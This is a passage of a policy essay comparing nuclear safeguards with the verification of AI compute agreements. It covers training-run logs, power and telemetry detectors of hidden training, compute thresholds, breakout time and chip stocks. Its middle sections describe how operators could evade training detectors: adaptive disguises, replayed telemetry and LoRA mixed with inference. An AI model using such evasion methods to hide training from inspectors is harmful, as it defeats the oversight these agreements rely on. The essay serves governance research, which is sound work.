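Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, designed such a log in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model. Most later proposals for checking training runs build on or respond to this paper.

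Software built into each chip would occasionally compute a hash of the weights in the chip's memory, and the chip would store it where the owner can't alter it. A hash is a short string of numbers that changes completely if the weights change at all, and nobody can work back from it to the weights. The company would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the code, the settings, a record of the data and copies of the weights saved along the way.

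Inspectors would then pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the company would have to show which training run produced those weights and at what point. To check the answer, a computer that both sides trust would start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. A fingerprint that matches no transcript would point to a run the company had hidden.

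If a company with 100,000 chips had used 10,000 of them in a secret run, and each of those had stored at least one fingerprint during it, inspectors would need to check only about 30 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding one used in the run. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, and later proposals for a register include the same step.

Repeating the training is the difficult part, because even without cheating, two runs of the same step on different machines give slightly different weights. The chips round numbers off and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore need to allow some error, and a cheater can try to hide within it, just as a thief at a reprocessing plant could hide within the measurement error. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests a check that takes less computation. A model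 does unusually well for a while on data it has just seen, so an inspector can test whether each saved copy shows this effect on the data that the transcript lists for that stage. The check caught every previously published attack, but on models much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Catching disguised training

Since then, researchers have mostly worked on the simpler question of whether a chip is training at all. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to recent data-centre chips. The runs included training, chatbots, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program learned from some of these runs and then judged others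 in 30-second stretches. It was right 98.2% of the time, missing 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else.

That false-alarm rate is a problem when cheating is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 chips were secretly training, the program would flag 99 of them, along with about 3,060 chips doing permitted work. Inspectors could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but a permitted job that looks like training once will probably look like it again. They could also require stronger evidence for each alarm, but they would then miss more training.

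Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their program with 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds. The disguises included slowing the chip down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. When the program had learned from every disguise except the one being tested, it was right about 92% of the time on average. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of how the program worked. One monitored the training with a copy of the program and switched to another job whenever the copy began to detect it. The detection rate for the hardest disguise fell to 43%.

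Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the program caught at least 99.6% of it. However, the largest machine in those tests had eight chips, far fewer than the 100,000 in a leading training run.

The two expect detection to keep its advantage over concealment, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, however the training is disguised. But if an inspector measures only electricity use, the owner can attribute the extra power to extra customers. To check that claim, the inspector also needs reliable records of how much text the service handled.

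The bigger weakness is that the owner controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay old readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware protections would prevent this.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured from outside, clamping a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded five seconds at a time, at ten million readings a second. Their 930 recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of activity. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't learned from. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip's power draw briefly drops.

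Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training in four disguises. They tested a program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The program detected this one between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule that looks for the drop in power raised the figure to at least 98%, but they wrote that rule knowing which disguise had evaded detection.

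The four methods of disguise also cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. If a run the size of Grok 4's slowed by as much, 58 days' work for 100,000 H100s would take between 81 and 189 days, giving inspectors longer to notice.

These results come from a single chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. Someone cheating could space the updates further apart, so a real sensor would have to record for longer. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that the authority would need access to the hardware and probably a constant presence on site.

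Inspectors could sometimes start from an operator's declaration of what it is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to declared jobs, which is closer to how nuclear safeguards work.

### Training for what?

Even a perfect detector would show only that the chips are training a model. A model that forecasts the weather and a model that finds weaknesses in software are both trained with the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. They differ in their training data and in what they can do once trained.

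A detector can measure the enrichment of uranium, but nobody can measure a model's abilities from its weights in the same way. An evaluator has to run the model on a set of tasks, which may not test for every dangerous ability. Some rules avoid this testing by using the size of the training run as a rough proxy for danger.

The amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a use is forbidden when a little training can change what a large model will do. A company could build a model within the rules and later fine-tune it (train it a little further) to help with weapons, using a tiny share of the original computation. LoRA, which suits this kind of work, was the hardest disguise to detect in both experiments.

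Ansari warns that the boundary between training and inference may also stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers now get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Some training also looks more like inference than it used to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that scored well, so the chips can spend much of their time on forward passes.

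During inference, a model uses its chips in much the same way whether it is answering an officer's questions about targets or a student's questions about history. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), therefore suggest that governments make military AI easier to recognise. They point to Soviet long-range missiles, which in the early 1960s used the same rockets and launch sites as the country's space programme. A proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the United States wanted inspections to tell the two apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the two countries could limit missiles without inspections.

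Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies to create a similar difference deliberately, for example by requiring military systems to use distinct hardware or carry a verifiable marker. Companies might join to get access to government contracts. The missile case is only partly a precedent, because the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack. A state hiding a military AI system has no such reason to mark it, and the system would run just as well on commercial chips.

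### Inspecting without seeing the secrets

Vaynman and Volpe call proposals to govern general-purpose models through an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. Checking how a state uses such a model would probably require the state to disclose the model's algorithms, training data and applications. Governments have refused inspections on similar grounds. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, since ordinary spacecraft could also attack satellites. It added that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

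This is a strong argument against inspecting a model's purpose, but a weaker one against a power sensor that only needs to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their readings contain no weights, data or code.

Power readings can still leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who have worked out the structure of a neural network, and even its weights, from physical signals such as the magnetic field around a chip's cables. A company would have reason to fear a sensor that takes ten million readings a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp found that their program worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, because most of the useful signal changes slowly. An agreement could limit sensors to the slower rate, once someone had checked how much a spy could still learn at that rate.

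Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon. The radiation that identifies the plutonium also reveals classified details of the weapon's design. Their solution was an information barrier, a closed box that makes the full measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Some designs check for set properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, while others compare the object's radiation with radiation recorded from a known weapon.

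A box on a server rack could analyse the power signal in the same way and show one light for training and another for everything else. The owner would have to trust that the box sends nothing else out, and the inspectors would have to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it. The three parties to the plutonium project had the same difficulty, and they built prototypes but never put the system into use. AI adds another difficulty because developers change their training methods every few months, while plutonium's radiation changes slowly and predictably. The two sides would have to keep reopening the box to update it.

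## Is there a dangerous amount of compute, as there is of uranium?

With a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors don't have to judge what a model is for, but someone has to choose the cap. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar threshold since the 1970s. Theirs is based on both physics and policy, whereas compute thresholds are based almost entirely on policy.

### Eight kilograms and twenty-five

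The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to below 20%, it rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich that material further. The IAEA distinguishes these figures from critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. Squeezing the metal, or surrounding it with something that reflects neutrons back, lowers the critical mass. Unlike critical mass, the significant quantity allows for the metal a bomb-maker would lose while shaping the parts.

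An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s traces the figures to a 1967 United Nations report on nuclear weapons. The agency adopted them provisionally in 1977, on the advice of a panel of experts. According to the booklet, such goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", so policy has to play a part. One policy choice was to base the figures on what a newcomer would need to build a bomb. The booklet acknowledges that nuclear-armed states can build one with less material, but excludes their methods as special cases.

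Critics think the IAEA's figures are too high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recalls that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called them technically indefensible and wanted them cut about eightfold, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of highly enriched uranium. Those amounts would be enough for a skilled designer to produce a 1-kiloton explosion, about a fifteenth the size of Hiroshima's. The group estimated that even an unskilled designer would need only 6 kilograms of plutonium for a 20-kiloton explosion, compared with the IAEA's figure of 8.

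The US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and that its members treat any change as a political matter because the agency is short of money.

Inspectors have never applied the figure rigidly. When the booklet appeared, they aimed to notice if a typical research reactor was missing a single fuel assembly, containing at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. At a few large fuel plants, where measurements were too imprecise, they settled for detecting the loss of up to five significant quantities of low-enriched uranium.

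### Why 20%?

Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 20% line to an American memo of 1954. The United States wanted to sell research reactors abroad, and official policy required their fuel to be below weapons grade, which nobody had defined. Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, considered uranium of up to 10% safe in any quantity. Between 10% and 20%, he wanted to limit how much any one country held, using a rough formula for the least uranium that could produce a 1-kiloton explosion:

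M = 2 / C^1.7

M is the mass of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction that is uranium-235. The formula gives 31 kilograms at 20% and 2.3 kilograms at 93%. Hafstad thought that a bomb made from 20% uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity", and 20% fuel would reduce the reactors' performance only slightly. The 20% line was a compromise between limiting the bomb risk and preserving reactor performance.

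The mass limit that made the compromise safe soon disappeared. One popular type of American reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium at 20%, so a country that refuelled it would quickly exceed 31 kilograms. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% limit as well and began exporting weapons-grade fuel. It later spent decades undoing that policy and restored the 20% limit, but not the mass limit.

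The rules have an odd step at 20% enrichment. A significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium at 20% but 380 kilograms at 19.75%, although no physical threshold separates the two.

The step matters more now that companies plan small reactors that run on uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. In June 2024 five scientists, including Scott Kemp and Edwin Lyman, argued in the journal Science that this fuel can be used in a bomb without further enrichment (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel*, 2024). The American Nuclear Society's *Open letter to Science* (2024) raised concerns about the article but agreed that the risks need continual review. In January 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads said it was finalising plans for a National Academies study of the question (IPFM, *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of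 weapons usability*, 2025).

### How much of the work is already done

The percentage also says little about how close a state is to a bomb. Engineers measure an enrichment task in two ways, as the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains: by the uranium a plant must feed in, and by the separative work it must do. The standard formula for the work is:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

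P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. With 0.3% left in the waste, making 1 kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 units of work. The early steps take most of the work, because the plant has so much more uranium to process:

| Enrichment reached | Uranium still to process (kg) | Work done so far (units) | Share of the total |
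|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 24 | 128 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 193 | 100% |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also estimates that about 90% of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20% enrichment. It calculated that enriching Iran's 2025 stock of 60% uranium to 90% would take 564 separative work units beyond the 55,330 already used.

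Training differs from uranium enrichment because its operations add up in a straight line. A developer who stops at 10^25 operations has done a tenth of the work of a 10^26 run. A company just under a compute threshold therefore has much less of a head start than a country with a large stock of reactor fuel.

### The compute thresholds

Legislators and campaigners have chosen very different lines:

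| Rule | Line | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 operations | Safety plans and incident reports, mainly from large companies | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 |
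| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10^24 operations, or chips equal to 16 H100s | Ban on the training; chips only in monitored sites | Proposal |

The 2023 order's threshold for clusters corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published its draft treaty with a limit of 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers. That limit is about 6,000 times lower than the order's. No government has adopted the draft.

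Critics of the significant quantity want to cut it by a factor of eight. The thresholds for training compute differ by a factor of 100, and nobody can settle which is right with a calculation like Hafstad's. Politicians set the thresholds around the models that existed, without any measurement of what a model of a given size could do. In 2023, 10^25 operations was just under Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and 10^26 was above any known model.

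### A number that stands in for an ability

A piece of uranium well below the critical mass will not explode, but a somewhat larger piece may. Training compute has no such threshold. A model trained with 10^25 operations is not fundamentally different from one trained with nine-tenths as many, which fits the argument in AI Frontiers that AI's strategic value rises gradually.

Regulators count training operations because models trained with more of them are, on average, more capable. But capability also depends on the data, the design of the network and what the developer does after the main training run. The 2023 order allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which may be worrying even when they are small.

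Compute figures are also hard to check. Ansari points out that the EU and American rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that neither has an independent technical way to verify them. Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from its chips and dates, but the estimate may be too rough to show which side of a threshold the model falls on.

### Algorithms improve

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, for example with better network designs or better-chosen data. A 2024 study by Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen nearly threefold each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1×10^25, two years later, and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 soon after.

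The estimate is uncertain. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed after two years could be anywhere from about 4×10^24 to 3×10^25 operations. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which may not track the abilities that worry governments. Still, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is a clear example of the decline. It matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took roughly 3×10^24 operations, compared with 2×10^25 for GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier.

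Bomb designs improve too. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and modern warheads typically have plutonium cores of 2 to 4 kilograms. That is at most a threefold gain in efficiency over many decades, and AI developers achieve roughly the same gain in a year. A significant quantity set in the 1970s is still usable, though arguably too high, while a compute threshold goes out of date within a few years.

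It isn't obvious whether an ageing threshold should be lowered or raised. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let smaller models reach that ability. If the danger lies in the newest models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise as those models grow. Grok 4's training compute is already about 50 times the EU's threshold. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise that threshold to 10^26. This would spare many ordinary developers, but it would also exempt models at least as capable as those the law originally covered.

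A regulator worried about both dangers could set a low compute threshold for light duties and a higher one for strict duties. This would cost more to run, and the low threshold would gradually cover many harmless models.

### Pooling

A state could in theory collect a bomb's worth of material by taking less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. The IAEA booklet describes this as unattractive because it would need the cooperation of many operators and their staff, any of whom might reveal the plan. It also says that countering every such scheme would require an inspection system that governments wouldn't accept.

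Compute is easier to combine than uranium. One company may control many data centres, and software can coordinate work across them without a large conspiracy. This is ordinary commercial practice. Google trained one of its early Gemini models across several data centres because no single one was big enough. Slow connections between sites waste some computing power, but developers have been reducing that waste.

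How much pooling weakens a rule depends on what the rule counts. The 2023 order's cluster threshold covered only machines in one data centre, so it would have missed a large run spread over several. A threshold on a model's total operations still covers a run that is spread out or that uses fewer chips over a longer period, but inspectors find such runs harder to notice. MIRI's limit on chips is so low partly for this reason. A set of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach even the draft's 10^24 operations.

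The legal thresholds also don't count the operations a finished model uses to answer questions. California counts later rounds of training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model below that threshold may still solve harder problems if its owner lets it compute for longer on each one. Nuclear rules have no equivalent problem, because a 10-kilogram stock of uranium doesn't grow to 25 kilograms with use.

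### The case for a first filter

Supporters of thresholds accept most of this. They say a threshold is only meant to identify the models that deserve a closer look, much as the agency uses a significant quantity to plan inspections without claiming that 8 kilograms of plutonium is a bomb. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and can report the figure without revealing its data or code. Most developers are far below the threshold, so the regulator can leave them alone and spend its time testing the others' models.

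The EU's law works roughly this way. A developer whose model is above 10^25 can argue that the model doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address, and the European Commission can also single out a model below the line. The Commission may change the line as algorithms and hardware improve, although Ansari notes that the law contains no formula for doing so. California requires a yearly review of its definitions.

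The defence is convincing where crossing the line only leads to tests and paperwork. A harmless developer caught by mistake then loses some time, and regulators can use other evidence to bring in a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The nuclear record gives more reason to doubt the promise of revision. The IAEA's 1977 figures were provisional, but its 2022 glossary still lists them, because lowering them would cost money and reopen an argument. If a compute threshold stayed fixed for only five years while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained just below it at the end could match one that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. It would be safer to schedule automatic changes, or at least to have the threshold lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, than to rely on a power to revise that nobody has to use.

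A ban is different because it allows no further review. MIRI's draft compensates by setting its compute limit far below what today's best models use and by restricting research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10^24 operations after about six years.

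## How much warning would a stock of chips give?

A threshold defines how much uranium or compute is too much. To act on it, governments also need to know how quickly a rival could reach that threshold and whether anyone would notice in time. Nuclear policy discusses this in terms of latency and breakout time, and both concepts have shaped the long dispute over Iran.

### Latency and breakout

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical means to build nuclear weapons but hasn't built any. Japan, with its enrichment and reprocessing plants, is the usual example. A latent state may not want a bomb, and it may be weeks or years away from having one.

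Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, once it decided to. Analysts calculate it from the state's stock of enriched uranium and the number and type of its centrifuges. It excludes later steps such as turning the uranium gas into metal, building the explosive parts and fitting the weapon to a missile. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran could produce the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon.

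The usual calculation also assumes that the state uses its known plants and wants only one bomb. A state that feared an air strike would prefer a hidden plant, and would probably want several bombs before revealing the first.

### A year's notice

Before the 2015 agreement, American officials thought that Iran was two or three months from a bomb's worth of material. They wanted to stretch that to a year, so that inspectors would have time to notice a breakout and governments would have time to respond. The breakout time depended on how fast Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it already had, and the agreement limited both. Iran could enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges and keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67%.

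The formula for enrichment work shows roughly why Iran would have needed a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb under these limits. A bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, and making that from natural uranium takes some 5,400 units of work. Starting with the permitted stock would cut that by nearly a fifth, to about 4,400 units. An old Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need 11 to 12 months.

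President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year and started enriching to 60% in 2021. By July 2024 the American secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks, and in May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at probably less than a week. Uranium at 60% needs only about 60 more units of work per bomb, which even the 5,060 old centrifuges could do in about five days. The same agency judged that Iran was almost certainly not building a weapon, so the short breakout time measured its ability, not its plans.

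### Losing track of the uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

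IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that just before the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency doesn't know how much is left or where it is.

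Iran agreed to a new inspection procedure in September 2025 and cancelled it in November. By February 2026 it had let inspectors into nearly all the sites that had not been bombed, but none of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Between then and early June, inspectors entered only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant, and they returned in September.

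That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency still didn't know where the fourth enrichment plant was. At the end of the month Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

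The bombing wrecked or badly damaged the known plants, which probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but nobody can now calculate it confidently. Inspectors have been unable to visit the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021. If Iran has a hidden hall with 1,000 of its oldest centrifuges and can reach the 60% enriched uranium, it could finish enriching enough for one bomb in under a month. A reliable estimate of warning time therefore requires an accurate count of centrifuges and uranium, and the same would be true of chips.

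### Why inspectors come every month

The IAEA plans its visits around a different delay, conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn material it already has into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
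| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These times are for a state that has already built the workshops it needs, practised on substitute materials, and made and tested the other parts of the weapon. They exclude transport and final assembly. Cochran quotes a rule that inspectors should detect a theft in about the time conversion takes. If inspectors came much less often, a state could take the material just after one visit and have the parts ready before the next.

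The IAEA used this reasoning to set three goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden theft of a bomb's worth of material. The goals are one month for plutonium or HEU ready for direct use in a weapon, three months if the same material is still in spent fuel, and one year for uranium that needs more enrichment. They are looser in states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activities. They are also a compromise, because a state could shape plutonium metal in less than a third of a month. Iran's 60% uranium falls under the one-month goal, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not verified it for 17 months.

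### From chips to days

Breakout time has a simple equivalent for compute:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, usually between a third and a half in large training runs. An H100 peaks at 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it does 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would therefore need 2.5×10^11 seconds of one chip's work, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

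| Chips | Length of the run | Chance that a monthly visit falls during it |
|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | 1 year | 100% |
| 29,000 | 100 days | 100% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 10% |

The last column assumes visits 30 days apart on dates the owner can't predict. An owner who knew the dates and had a million chips could start a run after one visit and finish weeks before the next. Even with unpredictable dates and only 100,000 chips, the run would on average be half done when inspectors arrived. Monthly inspections are too slow for the largest owners, and useful warning would require instruments that monitor continuously, such as the power sensors researchers have tested.

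The owner of a large civilian data centre can start a forbidden run without building anything new, by changing the program and taking enough chips off other work. Google's chips, equal to some 5 million H100s, could together do 10^26 operations in about 14 hours, although they are spread over many sites and no single run could use them all. By contrast, a state that breaks out with a commercial enrichment plant has to reconfigure the plant and then build the bomb.

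The table also shows that an agreement modelled on the Iran deal would have to keep every owner below about 7,900 unmonitored H100s to give a year's notice of a run of 10^26 operations. The Iran deal switched off most of the centrifuges at Natanz, but switching off most of the large cloud companies' chips would shut down services that millions of people use.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), among the works that apply breakout time to AI, defines it as how long an actor would take to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity, and lists the figure as an open research question. It also raises the question of how quickly a state could secretly make chips or build a data centre. Either would take far longer than converting an existing data centre, so chips already installed give the least warning.

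### What would slow a breakout

The three-day figure is a minimum. Nobody has publicly shown a training run that uses a million chips efficiently, and utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow, because more chips wait for one another and more fail. Developers also need time to collect and clean the data, write the code and test the design in smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments, not on the final training of the models it released. All of this work needs skilled staff, some of whom might talk to inspectors.

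Preparing for a prohibited training run takes time, but how much warning that adds depends on what the agreement allows. A company that legally trains models just below the threshold already has the data, code and staff, and it can pass off its experiments as preparation for a permitted model. The IAEA calculates its conversion times as if the state had done all its preparation in advance. Inspectors who applied the same caution to AI would count only the time the chips need to train the model.

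An inspector who catches a run early can try to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point, whereas a government that learns plutonium is missing has to find it first. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a complete shutdown could be very costly, because the same chips may be running valuable or critical services. It prefers methods that block large training runs and let other work continue.

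A company can resume a halted training run elsewhere from its saved weights, so anyone who plans to halt runs also has to secure those weights.

### A warning time that shrinks

Iran's breakout time fell because Iran broke the limits, but *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), uses a mathematical model to show that with AI it can fall while everyone obeys them. In the model, two rival countries pause the development of more capable AI but keep adding chips to serve customers, and one country is six months behind the other. If the laggard secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen frontier. If it resumes a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Detecting the violation and restarting the leader's own programme must together take less time than that,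 so a requirement to detect violations within ten months would be adequate on the first day but no longer adequate a year later.

Whether the countries would keep to such an agreement depends on whether they expect to gain by cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the cheating is detected in time, both go back to racing and get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or only about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

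As the window shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively to keep that 32% chance. At some point monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them, which in the example happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. Gan is testing a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years.

The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs without evidence. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although Gan calculates that the original leader would still reach the final milestone first if it restarted after a three-year pause. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Chips bought for ordinary business shorten the warning time, so an agreement would need either a limit on new chips or inspections that get faster each year.

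### Does latency deter or provoke?

Political scientists disagree about whether latency makes a state safer. Other states might hold back from attacking a latent state for fear of pushing it into building the bomb, or they might attack early, before the bomb exists. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds evidence that latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence, but also sets off conflicts and arms races. Japan has lived peacefully with its latency for decades, while Israel and the United States bombed Iran twice in nine months.

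In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that states bargain best with a moderate degree of nuclear latency, the capacity to build a bomb, because a state with very little nuclear technology can't credibly threaten to build one and a state that is close to a bomb can't credibly promise not to. By that argument, the owners of the largest data centres would struggle to reassure anyone, because they could break a promise within days.

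The collection by Kreps and colleagues begins to address similar questions about advanced AI. Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel forced to strike first. Karl Mueller thinks that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. He groups the ways to avert such an attack into protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival, for example through transparency.

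Building a site underground to protect it from attack can also make it harder to inspect. Eslami says Iran built underground sites because it feared American and Israeli attacks, and diplomats believe the plant that inspectors can't locate is in a tunnel network. If a government buried its data centres for the same reason, its rivals would have less warning of what it was doing there.

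## Does it help that chips wear out and go out of date?

A forbidden training run would come with the least warning if it used chips already in data centres, but AI chips usually stay in use for only three to six years. Plutonium that the United States separated in 1945 would still work in a bomb, so nuclear controls have to deal with almost all the fissile material that states have ever made.

### Stocks that outlast treaties

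Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years. In 50 years, plutonium-239 loses roughly 0.14% of its atoms. Weapon material from the Cold War will therefore remain unless someone uses it or disposes of it.

IPFM divides the world's stocks at the start of 2025 like this:

| | HEU (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
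| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |

Russia has about 88 tonnes of the plutonium in the first row and the United States has 38.4. France has about 6 tonnes, Britain 3.2 and China 3, and the other nuclear-armed states have less than a tonne each. The 140 tonnes equal 17,500 significant quantities.

The second row depends largely on promises. It includes plutonium from civil programmes, such as Britain's 116.8 tonnes, and weapon material that a government has promised not to use again. Governments are backing out of some of these promises. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and offered the material to industry instead. That October, Russia formally left a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States. France says it will make any new warheads it needs from material it freed by shrinking its arsenal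 in the 1990s.

Governments can destroy old stocks, but it takes a long time. In the most successful programme of this kind, Russia worked with the American government from 1993 to 2013 and diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations.

### The treaty that never started

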